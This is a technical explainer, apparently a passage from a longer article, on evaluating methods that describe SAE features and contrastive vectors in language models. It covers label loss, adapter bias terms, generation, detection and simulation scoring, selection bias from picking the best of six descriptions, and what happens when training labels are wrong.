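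|---|---|---|
| names | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| of | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| rivers | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| closing quotation mark | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| end of turn | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| **Average loss (nats)** | **1.09** | **0.79** |

When generating freely, one reader would produce a correct paraphrase and the other would produce "names of mountains", yet the second has the lower loss. Teacher forcing helps the first reader, which puts 90 per cent probability on "rivers" once it is given "names of". But its low probability for "names" has already added 3.9 nats to its loss.

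A judge that scores meaning would rank these readers in the opposite order. Meng and colleagues evaluate their reader with a judge model that accepts synonyms, as well as descriptions broader or narrower than the reference. For one feature, the reference is "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the reader wrote "forever". The two share no words, so a reader that put nearly all its probability on "forever" would have a very high loss on that label. Yet "forever" is arguably the better description, because the feature is consistently most active on that word.

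Learning a stock phrase can lower the loss more than learning the content of a label. Suppose half the labels in a dataset begin "The assistant is", and an untrained model gives this opening a probability of 1 in 1,000. Raising that to 1 in 2 lowers the loss by 6.2 nats on each label that starts this way. Identifying which of four equally likely subjects the vector represents lowers it by only 1.4 nats. Training will push the adapter towards both, but the opening is the same for many vectors, so a bias term alone can produce it.

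Length also affects the loss, because a model that assigns high probability to further text assigns low probability to the closing quotation mark. Untrained readouts tend to be long. The readout for feature 41101, about a small hill, gave two definitions and then added that it might be a burial site. With the Wikipedia descriptions, part of this loss is unavoidable. Pepper and colleagues asked Claude for two descriptions of the same topic, one of 5 to 10 words and one of 10 to 20, so nothing in the vector could indicate which length comes next.

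Losses on different datasets are therefore hard to compare. The scalar affine adapter has a loss of 1.366 on the Wikipedia descriptions and 1.787 on Llama Scope. The difference could mean topic vectors are easier to read, or that Claude's descriptions are more predictable, especially after the first part of a name.

### The Llama Scope losses

Pepper and colleagues compared adapters on held-out features from Llama Scope SAEs at layer 19. Each adapter in the table adds something to the one above it.

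| Adapter | Validation loss | Perplexity | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, h | 4.834 | 126 | |
| Scale-only, αh | 4.543 | 94 | 0.291 |
| Scalar affine, αh + b | 1.787 | 6.0 | 2.756 |
| Scalar affine + low-rank, r = 64 | 1.619 | 5.0 | 0.168 |

The scalar affine adapter cuts the model's uncertainty about each label token from the equivalent of 126 equally likely choices to six. Every row uses the same vectors and labels, so the entropy term is constant and all of the improvement comes from a smaller KL divergence. Nobody knows how much of the remaining 1.619 nats a better adapter could remove.

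Adding the bias b accounts for 2.756 of the 3.215 nats between the first row and the last, which is why Pepper and colleagues say the bias provides about 85 per cent of the improvement.

Every row of the table includes the vector, so the 85 per cent is the effect of adding b to an adapter that already has h. The other 15 per cent is therefore not a measure of the vector's contribution. Part of the effect of adding b may be that it makes h usable. A model that is about to write a dictionary definition may gain little from the vector, whereas a model that b has prepared to write a short feature label may gain a lot. In the table, this joint improvement counts towards b because b was added second. It would have counted towards the vector if αh had been added after b.

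Pepper and colleagues do not report the loss of an adapter with b alone. If that loss were 2.5, adding the vector and the low-rank term would lower it by 0.88 nats, or 27 per cent of the total improvement. If it were 4.0, adding them would lower it by 2.38 nats, or 74 per cent. The losses of 2.5 and 4.0 are invented, but both are compatible with every figure in the table.

In the same calculation on Pepper and colleagues' other datasets, adding b provides about 80 per cent of the improvement on the Wikipedia vectors and more than 99 per cent on the smaller of two SAEs for Gemma-2-9B. This percentage is a poor measure of how much the descriptions convey about the vector. With the scalar affine adapter, a search using the best of six descriptions still ranked the right Wikipedia topic first 79.4 per cent of the time. With only b, the input would be the same for every topic, so the search could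 hardly ever be right.

The two findings are compatible because they come from different measures. Most label tokens are fairly predictable once the model has learned the style. Only a few identify the topic, and those are the ones a researcher wants.

### What the bias learned

Pepper and colleagues examined the bias b by giving trained adapters a zero vector, which makes αh zero, so the model receives only b.

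The adapter trained on Llama Scope labels produced "references to specific locations and their characteristics". The one trained on Goodfire labels produced "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives", and when Pepper and colleagues sampled more outputs at random, many also began with "The assistant is". Both quoted labels are vague, though each is plausible for some SAE feature.

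The adapters trained on Wikipedia topics gave much more specific answers. Llama-3.1-8B's output was "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin", and Qwen-2.5-14B's was "the 1976 outbreak of the Ebola virus in Zaire", although the input contained no composer or outbreak. This is probably because Pepper and colleagues had told Claude that every description must identify its topic uniquely, and had given "German poet and writer of the 19th century" as an example of one that was too vague. Specificity was therefore part of the style the bias learned, so a precise description is not by itself evidence that the vector influenced the output.

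The subject matter seems partly accidental. Random samples leaned towards Russian culture for the Llama model, music for Qwen-2.5-7B, and science and history for Qwen-2.5-14B, although all three adapters were trained on the same set of topics. The zero vector is also an unusual input, since every training vector had length one. These outputs show the effect of b alone, which may differ from its effect when added to a real vector.

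In a second experiment, Pepper and colleagues varied the balance between b and the vector h. They converted the Goodfire labels to capitals, trained a scalar affine adapter on them, and generated descriptions of 1,000 features at six injection scales. The scale multiplies h but not b, so b has the most influence at low scales.

| Injection scale | Descriptions in capitals | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
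| 0.5 | 100.0% | 12.6% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 28.3% |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% |
| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% |

At a scale of 0.5, every description followed the format of the training labels, but only about one in eight of the texts written from the descriptions activated the feature. Raising the scale to 1.3 more than tripled that share and barely changed the format. Beyond 2.1, the format's capitals mostly disappeared and the share of texts that activated the feature fell.

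Feature 41101, the one for event-handling code, follows this pattern. At 0.5 the description was "THE ASSISTANT IS EXPLAINING HOW TO USE A NEW CONCEPT OR FEATURE". At 1.3 and 2.1 it was "EVENT HANDLING AND CALLBACKS IN PROGRAMMING". At 5.5 it was "on" or "at".

Pepper and colleagues conclude that the bias supplies the format and a default interpretation, while the vector supplies the specific meaning. The results mostly support this, but the two roles aren't fully separate. The bias also adds some content, such as an assistant explaining things. The vector, in turn, depends on the bias, since the hit rate drops at high scales, where the vector overwhelms the bias. This is another reason not to attribute the 85 per cent to one and the 15 per cent to the other.

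The capitals made almost no difference to how well the descriptions worked. When Pepper and colleagues chose the best of six descriptions for each feature and tested it again, the hit rate was 60.7 per cent for the adapter trained on capitals and 61.8 per cent for the standard one. Cross-entropy would penalise each adapter heavily at the start of nearly every label in the other's training set, only because the letters are in the wrong case.

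## How descriptions are tested against the model's behaviour

Capital letters made almost no difference to the hit rate because it comes from generation scoring, which doesn't use reference labels. Pepper and colleagues use generation scoring for most of their SAE results and add detection scoring for some. Earlier research relied mainly on simulation scoring. Contrastive vectors have no SAE encoder to show when they are active, so Pepper and colleagues check whether a text search using the description finds the right topic.

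### Generation scoring

The research group EleutherAI described generation scoring in 2024 as a way to test whether a description is precise enough. In their version, Pepper and colleagues prompt the same language model that contains the feature to "Produce a VERY SHORT conversation which exhibits" the description. For "event listener and callback functions in code", the model might write a user's question about responding to a button click and an assistant's reply with a line of code. The model picks its words partly at random, so ten attempts give ten different conversations.

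The code converts each conversation to the model's normal chat format before checking whether the feature is active. A conversation is a hit if the feature's activity is above zero at any token except the special first token, where many Llama Scope features are spuriously active. The hit rate is the share of conversations that are hits, and coverage is 1 if there is at least one hit and 0 otherwise. Pepper and colleagues then average the hit rate and coverage over all the features tested.

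Neither measure accounts for how strongly a feature is active. Pepper and colleagues chose this rule because typical strengths differ widely between features, and some features are active on single tokens while others stay active for many. But the rule makes the test too easy for features that are often weakly active. For example, if a feature were active somewhere in 40 per cent of short conversations, whatever their subject, an irrelevant description would have a hit rate of 40 per cent and a more than 99 per cent chance of at least one hit in ten conversations. A feature that is active whenever an assistant starts to answer would give every description a perfect score, because every test text contains an assistant.

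Adding a control group of texts prevents a feature that is equally active on everything from giving every description a perfect score. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had a language model write five texts that should activate the feature and five neutral ones that should not. They took the feature's highest activity in each text, and a description passed if the average was higher for the first group. Even a tiny difference was enough to pass, and they acknowledge that such a threshold may oversimplify.

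Low hit rates are hard to interpret too. EleutherAI tested 300 explanations of GPT-2 features and found that a significant fraction led to no activating sentences. Either the explanations left out necessary context or the model writing the examples was not good enough. Very short conversations also can't contain a pattern that takes several paragraphs to develop. And because the model under study writes the texts, a 70B model may get higher hit rates than an 8B model partly because it writes better. Comparing two descriptions of the same feature is safer, since the same model writes the texts for both.

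A description can also have a perfect hit rate while covering only part of what activates the feature. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Every text written from the description "'stop' after 'don't'" would activate it, so the test would not show that the description omits "won't".

### Detection scoring

Detection scoring uses existing texts for which the feature's activity is already known. A judge model reads the description and a set of snippets, then decides which snippets should activate the feature. Pepper and colleagues run this test with delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, and use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the judge. The result is an F1 score, which combines two shares:

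F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of the judge's picks that activate the feature. Recall is the share of the activating snippets that the judge picks. In EleutherAI's version, equal numbers of activating snippets come from each tenth of the feature's range of activity. A description that fits only the strongest examples therefore reduces recall, but it would not reduce the score in generation scoring.

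The score penalty for an overly broad description depends on which non-activating snippets the researcher includes. Suppose the "stop" feature has 20 activating snippets, half with "don't" and half with "won't", and 20 non-activating ones, and that the judge applies the description without mistakes. For the table, suppose also that one in five texts written from the broad description happens to contain "don't stop" or "won't stop".

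| Description | F1 with random non-activating texts | F1 with other uses of "stop" | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word "stop" | 1.00 | 0.67 | 20% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 100% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

Random snippets almost never contain "stop", so the description that is too broad scores as well as the correct one. EleutherAI noted this problem and tried drawing counterexamples from features with similar decoder directions, but considered the method unfinished. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which uses feature activity as a training signal for its explainer, includes a harder test with human judges. Three annotators each saw descriptions of 50 features, with two texts per feature. One text strongly activated the feature, and the other was similar in meaning but did not activate it at all.

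Detection tests also contain a far higher proportion of activating text than ordinary writing does. In a later experiment, EleutherAI gave Llama 3.1 8B a text and descriptions of SAE features and asked which features were active at the last token. The model was right about roughly 90 per cent of the inactive features and 42 per cent of the active ones. This SAE has 131,000 features, of which only about 50 are active at a time, so a 10 per cent error rate across all the inactive features would wrongly mark about 13,000 as active.

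Detection scoring may favour the reference labels when Pepper and colleagues compare them with adapters. They point out that it reuses the kind of activating examples from which a model wrote the labels, while an adapter receives only the vector. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the current version of delphi draws its examples for explaining and for testing with the same random seed, so 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature had also gone to the explainer. That figure doesn't apply directly to Pepper and colleagues' results, because they took their labels from other pipelines.

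### Simulation scoring

In simulation scoring, a language model reads the description and predicts how active the feature will be at every token of a text. The researcher then computes the Pearson correlation between the simulated activity s and the real activity a, pooling the tokens of all the texts:

r = covariance(a, s) / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of s).

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activity, and a score near 0 means the two are unrelated. The scale of the predictions doesn't matter, since doubling them all leaves r unchanged.

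Suppose a feature is active only on the first "stop" in two short texts, "please don't stop" and "the bus stop", where each word counts as one token. A simulator given the description "the word 'stop'" predicts activity on both. Half of its positive predictions are wrong, yet the correlation between predicted and actual activity is 0.63. If the second text did not contain "stop", the correlation would be 1. EleutherAI criticised simulation scoring for this leniency towards broad descriptions.

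The choice of texts affects the score in other ways. For OpenAI's GPT-2 neurons, the test set mixes the texts that activate a neuron most strongly with random ones. Chen took 400 of these neurons, for which GPT-4's published simulations had an average correlation of 0.160. A rule that predicted constant activity throughout the first five texts and none in the rest scored 0.227 without using the descriptions or the content of the texts, because OpenAI's files list the most strongly activating texts first. GPT-4 did not see that order, so it can't have used this shortcut. But the comparison shows that a simulator could score fairly well by identifying which texts activate a neuron, without identifying which words do.

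Chen also built a cleaner test by cutting passages from ordinary web text at random positions. A simulator based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with the descriptions shuffled among features, so the descriptions did help. This control is analogous to shuffling the vectors when measuring the label loss, and it could be added to generation and detection scoring just as easily.

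Simulation is the only one of these three tests in which the strength of the activity matters, and existing descriptions predict it poorly. When EleutherAI considered only features that were already active, the predicted strengths correlated with the real ones at about 0.1 to 0.2. Detection scoring can't reveal this weakness. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) demonstrates this with 80 synthetic features, each with one correct explanation and one that reverses which of two active texts has the stronger activation. Both explanations classify every text correctly as active or inactive, so a yes-or-no test can't distinguish them.

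Simulation is more expensive than detection, however. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B costs $588 for detection, $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation, and $18,700 for the more expensive form, in which the simulator writes out a prediction for one token after another. Simulation is not clearly a better measure. When people rated 81 descriptions, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

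### Finding the right topic

For a contrastive vector, the researcher knows which topic was in the prompt and can check a description against it. Pepper and colleagues build a search index with one document for each of their roughly 50,000 Wikipedia topics. Each document contains the article's title and all of Claude's descriptions of the topic. They use an off-the-shelf embedding model to convert the documents and the adapter's description into vectors, then rank the documents by how close they are to the description. Recall@1 is the share of descriptions for which the right topic ranks first, and recall@100 is the share for which it ranks in the top 100.

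On held-out topics, an untrained readout had a recall@1 of only 0.04 per cent, against the full-rank adapter's 82.9.

Still, retrieval only compares text with text. The language model under study doesn't run again after writing the description, and nobody checks whether the description predicts anything the model does. In this respect, retrieval is closer to the label loss than to generation scoring, since the documents contain the held-out topic's reference labels. It tolerates differences in wording much better than the loss does, because a paraphrase usually lands near the original. It probably also tolerates some false details. For example, a description that named the poet Heinrich Heine but gave the wrong century could well retrieve the right document.

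Retrieval can also fail when a description is good. To estimate how often, Pepper and colleagues told Qwen-2.5 models the topic and asked them to describe it without naming it. They scored these descriptions with the same search and treated the result as a ceiling. Adapters trained for the same models scored below this ceiling at every size from 7B to 72B, but the gap was smaller for larger models.

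### Choosing the best of six descriptions

Pepper and colleagues give each method six candidate descriptions per feature. An adapter generates its six at different injection scales, while the reference labels supply either six copies of the same label or the original and five paraphrases. In the current version of the paper, the researchers score all six candidates, choose the best one for each feature, then test it again with a different random seed and report only the second score.

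The second test is necessary because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose all six candidates are the same label, with a true hit rate of 50 per cent, and the model writes ten conversations for each. The average score is 5 hits out of 10. The chance that a single attempt gets no more than 5 is 62 per cent, but the chance that all six do is only 0.62⁶, or about 6 per cent. So the best score is nearly always 6 or more. If F(k) is the probability that one attempt gets at most k hits, the expected best score is

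Σ (1 − F(k)⁶), summed over k from 0 to 9,

which comes to 6.97 hits, or about 70 per cent. The label appears to have gained 20 points, but all six candidates were the same. A fresh test of the "best" copy would bring the expected score back to 50 per cent.

The size of the error depends on the true hit rate:

| True hit rate of all six copies | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 8% |
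| 10% | 23% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 90% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% |

Coverage is even more sensitive to repeated attempts. With a true hit rate of 2 per cent, an attempt of ten conversations contains at least one hit 18 per cent of the time, and six such attempts contain at least one 70 per cent of the time. If researchers took the best of six attempts without a second test, a nearly useless label would usually count as covering the feature.

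The first version of Pepper and colleagues' paper, from February 2026, reported the best of the six scores for each feature, without a fresh test. Its headline result for the 70B model was 71 per cent for the adapter and 63 per cent for the labels it was trained on. In the later version, these figures are 70 and 50 per cent.

Selection on noise explains why the labels would lose more than the adapter. Six copies of a label are identical, and six paraphrases probably differ only a little, so much of the advantage of picking the best of six over a single attempt is luck. An adapter gives different descriptions at different scales. For the adapter trained on capitals, choosing the best scale for each feature raised the hit rate from at most 42.8 per cent to 60.7 per cent, even on the second test. The standard adapter for the 8B model also lost little between versions, falling from 62.8 per cent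 to 61.8 per cent, though the later figure is for a sample of 1,000 features.

It is less clear whether noise accounts for the whole 13-point fall. The first version's 63 per cent was for the original label plus five paraphrases. About a fifth of the features had no hits from any of those six candidates, so luck can't have raised their scores. For the rest, it could have added roughly 20 points at most, and only if the true hit rates were near the middle of the range. The overall limit is therefore about 16 points, and a fall of 13 would be surprisingly close to it. Six identical copies of the label scored 54.8 per cent in the first version, and noise could easily explain a fall from there to 50. The fresh test therefore explains the direction of the change well, but another difference in the comparison may have contributed to its size.

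Detection scores are also noisy for individual features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored SAE features using different random samples of activating examples. Stable differences between features accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in detection scores in one model and 7 per cent in another. For simulation scores, the estimates were slightly below zero and so showed no sign of stable differences. Averages over many features changed much less, so an average over thousands of held-out features can be informative even when the score for any one of them is not.

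A fresh random seed doesn't solve the equivalent problem in topic retrieval, because the same description always gets the same rank. Taking the best of six raised the full-rank adapter's recall@1 from 82.9 to 93.7 per cent in the first version, but choosing the best one requires knowing the right topic, which a researcher with an unknown vector wouldn't know. The single-attempt figure is therefore the more realistic guide. Choosing by hit rate is more practical, because it needs only the SAE's encoder and some computing time.

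### Broad descriptions and specific ones

Pepper and colleagues choose the best description separately for each test. A method's hit rate and F1 score can therefore come from different descriptions of the same feature, so a method can do well on both tests without producing any one description that does well on both.

They examined the difference in two adapters for the 70B model, with 1,000 features each. For every feature, they compared the description with the highest detection score to the one with the highest hit rate. They then ranked the features by how much the two tests disagreed. These two pairs are among the five most extreme for the scalar affine adapter:

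| Feature | Best description for | Description | F1 | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10243 | detection | "Syntactic formatting patterns in programming languages" | 0.95 | 0% |
| 10243 | generation | "SIMD instruction patterns in assembly code" | 0.17 | 100% |
| 6603 | detection | "Technical and historical explanations of software and technology" | 0.86 | 0% |
| 6603 | generation | "Windows operating system release history and timeline" | 0.00 | 100% |

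SIMD instructions, which let a processor perform the same operation on several numbers at once, are a very small part of what "programming languages" covers. Pepper and colleagues find the same pattern in all ten pairs they print: a broad category scores well in detection, and something specific within it scores well in generation.

For both adapters, in 17 of the 20 features with the largest disagreements, the description with the best hit rate also came from a higher injection scale than the one with the best detection score. If neither test tended towards higher scales, a split at least this uneven in this direction would occur about once in 800 tries. Feature 6603 is an exception, as its best description for detection came from scale 2.1 and its best for generation from scale 1.3. The pattern fits the experiment with capitals, in which low scales gave the bias more influence and produced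 vaguer descriptions.

Pepper and colleagues chose these cases because the disagreement was extreme, so the cases don't show how often the tests disagree or by how much on a typical feature. But the selection didn't favour any particular direction, so the pattern in the scales is probably real.

Their explanation is that a feature has a core of concepts that activate it strongly and a periphery of related ones that activate it less reliably. A broad description covers the periphery and so improves recall, while a specific one leads the model to write about the core. This would explain many of the results, but feature 6603 doesn't fit very well. An F1 of zero means the judge correctly matched no activating snippets to the description about Windows. If the history of Windows were core to the feature, at least some of those snippets should have been about it. The history of Windows may instead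 be a minor topic that activates the feature reliably but perhaps only weakly, since any activity above zero counts as a hit.

The high detection scores for broad descriptions may also be due more to the test than to the features. If the non-activating snippets are mostly random web text, "formatting patterns in programming languages" separates them well from the activating snippets of almost any feature for code. The description would fit thousands of other features equally well. Its hit rate of zero is a useful warning, because it shows that code in general does not activate this feature.

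The better description depends on the adapter user's task. A broad description misses fewer texts when searching for those in which a feature might be active, but a specific one works better for writing an example that activates the feature. Pepper and colleagues see this as a reason to keep several descriptions from different scales instead of permanently choosing one label.

### What activating texts leave out

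Generation, detection and simulation scoring all test what makes a feature active, but not what the active feature does to the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but makes the model more likely to produce words about war. Together, these inputs and outputs suggest expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A description that mentioned only business competition could do very well on all three tests and still miss the feature's effect on the output.

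Gur-Arieh and colleagues test whether a description captures a feature's effect on output by holding the feature at a high level while the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think". They do the same with two randomly chosen features, then give a judge model the description and the three sets of continuations. The description passes if the judge picks the set from the described feature. Random guessing would pick the correct set a third of the time.

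Gur-Arieh and colleagues used this test to compare descriptions based on activating texts with descriptions based on the words a feature makes more likely. Descriptions based on activating texts were generally better at predicting what activates a feature and worse at predicting its effects, often by large margins. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. The output test is fairly noisy, as the researchers acknowledge, partly because it is hard to find a level that affects the text without ruining it.

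The two kinds of description often agree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests, and judged 41 pairs similar. In 23 pairs the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, in another 23 the output-based description was more general, and in 13 the two had no clear connection. A high hit rate is therefore weak evidence about how strengthening the feature would change the model's behaviour.

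## What happens when the reference labels are wrong

Cross-entropy treats every reference label as correct, but many labels do badly on behavioural tests, and readers trained on those labels sometimes do better than the labels themselves. A reader tends to correct errors that are independent across labels and to learn errors that many labels share.

### How often labels are wrong

Before training their reader, Meng and colleagues checked 200 randomly chosen SAE features from layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B by hand. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features with automated descriptions. For 155, the texts that activated the feature most strongly had no clear pattern in common, so a short label probably couldn't have described the feature well. Of the other 45, 23 (11.5 per cent of the sample) had accurate labels and 22 had inaccurate ones.

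Other SAEs may have better labels, but Neuronpedia's also did poorly in the human test in *SAEExplainer*. Using those labels, annotators correctly identified which of two similar texts activated the feature for an average of 31 out of 50 features, compared with 25 expected from guessing. With SAEExplainer's own descriptions, they averaged 43.67, so most of these features have a pattern that a better description could convey.

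### Why a reader can do better than its labels

Pepper and colleagues compare their adapter to a regression, in which a fitted line can be more accurate than the data points it came from. Suppose someone takes 100 temperature readings while a room warms at a steady rate, and each reading has a random error of about 1 degree. A straight line fitted to the readings has a typical error of only 0.14 degrees, because errors in opposite directions mostly cancel. If the thermometer also reads 2 degrees too high, the line will be 2 degrees too high as well, however many readings there are. In general,

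average squared error of the fit = c² + σ²p/n,

where c is the error common to all the readings, σ² is the variance of the independent errors, p is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of readings. A curve with as many parameters as readings can pass through every point, so it copies every error.

The formula doesn't apply directly to labels, which are words, not numbers. But the scalar affine adapter fits 4,097 parameters to about 41,000 Goodfire labels, so it also has little capacity to learn the errors in individual labels.

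*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument for cross-entropy. For example, a group of vectors might all have the same correct label out of ten possible ones. The labeller knows the answer 20 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the ten at random. A reader with the lowest possible loss learns the labeller's probabilities, shown in the first row below. The second row is for a labeller who always makes the same mistake.

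| Labeller's errors | Probability of the right label | Probability of the likeliest wrong label | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| spread over all ten labels | 0.28 | 0.08 | always right |
| always the same wrong label | 0.20 | 0.80 | always wrong |

Sampling from these probabilities would make the reader exactly as accurate as the labeller. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable label. This removes scattered errors, but when the most probable label is wrong, the reader gives the wrong answer every time. In the second row, this makes the reader less accurate than the labeller.

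Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess by training a model on games between players rated no higher than 1000. The model played at a rating of about 1500 when it nearly always chose its most likely move. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled the errors by simulating 100 experts, each of whom had only 20 per cent of the facts about a fictional world right. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the experts' statements. The experts' mistakes were independent, and with greedy decoding the model completed more than 80 per cent of the facts correctly. With ordinary sampling, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'. Abreu and colleagues caution that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote among them may not help.

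In both experiments, many sources gave evidence on the same question. An SAE feature usually has only one label, so any other evidence about its meaning has to come from the labels of other features. An adapter can use those labels only if similar vectors tend to have similar meanings.

Pepper and colleagues offer regression as a possible explanation, but they did not test it by adding random errors to the labels. They found that the adapter's hit rate rises with the number of labelled vectors, with diminishing returns after 20,000 to 30,000. This fits the explanation, but more data would probably help even if every label were correct.

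### Adapters compared with their own labels

The table shows Pepper and colleagues' results on held-out features from the 70B model's Goodfire SAE and the 8B model's Llama Scope SAEs. The scores come from a fresh test of the best of six descriptions. The 8B adapters in the table learned from Llama Scope labels.

| Descriptions | 70B hit rate | 70B detection F1 | 8B hit rate | 8B detection F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
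| Original label, six copies | 50.0% | 0.673 | 36.6% | 0.722 |
| Original label and five paraphrases | 60.4% | 0.701 | 41.1% | 0.712 |
| Untrained readout | 48.1% | 0.538 | 30.1% | 0.577 |
| Scalar affine adapter | 66.8% | 0.760 | 46.1% | 0.706 |
| Scalar affine + low-rank adapter | 69.7% | 0.747 | 44.6% | 0.722 |

For the 70B model, both adapters beat the labels on both tests. The detection result is more impressive because that test may favour the labels. For the 8B model, the adapters have higher hit rates than the labels, but the better one only ties the labels on detection.

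Paraphrasing the labels adds no new evidence about the feature, yet it raises the 70B model's hit rate by 10.4 points, over half of the best adapter's 19.7-point lead over the labels. Different wordings lead the model to write different texts, and the selection step can pick whichever wording works. The adapter's lead over the paraphrases is 9.3 points for the 70B model and 3.1 points for the 8B model's Goodfire SAE. In Gemma-2-9B, the best adapter had no lead over the paraphrases, scoring 38.9 per cent against 39.1 for the paraphrases and 32.6 for the labels.

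A single description from the adapter may be worse than the label. On the 8B Goodfire SAE, a single label has an average hit rate of 50.8 per cent. The adapter trained on capitals, which nearly matched the standard adapter when each had six attempts, reached at most 42.8 per cent at any one injection scale. The standard adapter's advantage on this SAE therefore probably depends on having several different descriptions and using the feature's activity to choose one, and not mainly on averaging out errors in the labels.

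Another result suggests that much of the adapter's accuracy comes from the frozen model. A scalar affine adapter trained only on Wikipedia topics had a hit rate of 39.3 per cent on Llama Scope features, compared with 36.6 per cent for the features' labels. It had never seen an SAE label, so it can't have averaged out the labels' errors. Its detection score was much lower than the labels' score, at 0.519 against 0.722. But even an untrained readout of the 70B model nearly matches the labels' hit rate. The frozen model can already interpret many of these vectors, and training on imperfect labels may be enough to make it more reliable.

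### The generic label of feature 41101

Feature 41101, which responds to event-handling code, is the paper's main example of an adapter correcting a label. The label, "The assistant should complete a code snippet", had a hit rate of 2 per cent, while the adapter's descriptions at three injection scales scored 100, 98 and 100 per cent. The feature was in the validation set, so the adapter had never trained on its label.

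However, the adapter had almost certainly trained on the same generic sentence. Of the 50 other features with this label, about 45 were probably in the training set, which held nine-tenths of the data. Each pushed the adapter towards the generic sentence, but together they make up only about 0.1 per cent of all the labels, and many other code features presumably have more specific ones. For vectors similar to this one, the specific labels seem to have outweighed the generic sentence. The specific labels could not outweigh it in the earlier toy case, where 60 per cent of labels were generic.

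Pepper and colleagues call the example cherry-picked but not unique. They counted features for which none of the texts written from the label or its paraphrases was a hit, while at least one adapter description scored ten out of ten. They found 30 such features among 4,541 in the 8B Goodfire SAE (0.7 per cent) and 87 among 3,243 in Llama Scope (2.7 per cent). They do not report how many features show the opposite pattern, in which the label works perfectly and every adapter description fails.

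These extreme cases explain only a small part of the average improvement. Even if all 30 Goodfire features went from 0 to 100 per cent, the average hit rate would rise by only 0.7 points, whereas the adapter leads the labels by 8.4 points. Most of the gain must therefore come from smaller improvements on many more features.

### Errors that many labels share

When every label has the same flaw, as in the experiment with capitals, the adapter copies it because it has no examples without the flaw to learn from. It would also copy a factual error or omission common to all the labels.

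Automated labels have this kind of omission because their writers usually see the texts that activate a feature but not its effect on the model's output. An adapter trained on these labels therefore learns to describe only the inputs. More labels from the same pipeline would not fix this, and hit rates and detection scores would not reveal it, because they also ignore the feature's effect on the output.

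Vagueness is another shared flaw, and it occurs even in labels that people write carefully. The experts who wrote the labels McCann studied sometimes knew their labels were incomplete. They added notes to 70 features, and 39 of the notes qualified the label with words such as "mostly", "sometimes" or "except". If a reader is trained on the short labels alone, its training data omits these qualifications.

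Some repeated labels may be harmless. The 101 features labelled "plural nouns" are spread over 18 layers of two models, and a model can represent the same concept in several layers, so the label may be right for all of them. But the label doesn't describe how any two of these features differ.

McCann points out that detection scoring can't identify the problem, since it tests one feature at a time. If the label "plural nouns" predicts when a feature is active, it scores highly even if it would do equally well for 100 other features. Generation scoring has a similar weakness. It revealed the flaw in feature 41101's label because that feature is active on only a narrow range of code, but texts full of plural nouns might activate all the features labelled "plural nouns".

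To remedy this, McCann proposes *discrimination scoring*, which compares a feature with others that are active on similar texts. For each of these neighbours, the researcher collects texts that activate only the original feature and texts that activate only the neighbour. A judge model then rates how well the original feature's description fits each text. The score is the share of pairs in which the original feature's text gets the higher rating, so a description that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, McCann estimates that this takes roughly 32 times the resources of a detection score.

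Another proposal, which takes less compute, is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features with exactly the same label. This would be easy to evade, because rewording "plural nouns" as "nouns in the plural" would avoid the penalty without making the label more specific. McCann did not test either method with a judge model, so nobody knows yet how the trained adapters would score.

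### Agreement with labels and accuracy

If the labels contain errors, agreement with them is a poor measure of an adapter's accuracy. Li and colleagues report both simulation scores and agreement with the labels for held-out Llama Scope features. They measured agreement by having GPT-4.1-mini rate how similar each description was to the label. Both measures are multiplied by 100 here.

| Source of the description | Agreement with label | Simulation score |
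|---|---|---|
| The reference label itself | 100 | 43.3 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 |
| Label of the nearest training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Untrained readout, best of five scales | 40.1 | 36.4 |

The reference labels have a lower simulation score than the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. If the model had reproduced every label, its agreement with them would have risen by 24 points, but its simulation score would have fallen by 1.8. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise in the labels. The difference in simulation score is small, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so it is only modest evidence that the model is better than its labels. It is much stronger evidence that the model's disagreements with the labels are not all mistakes.

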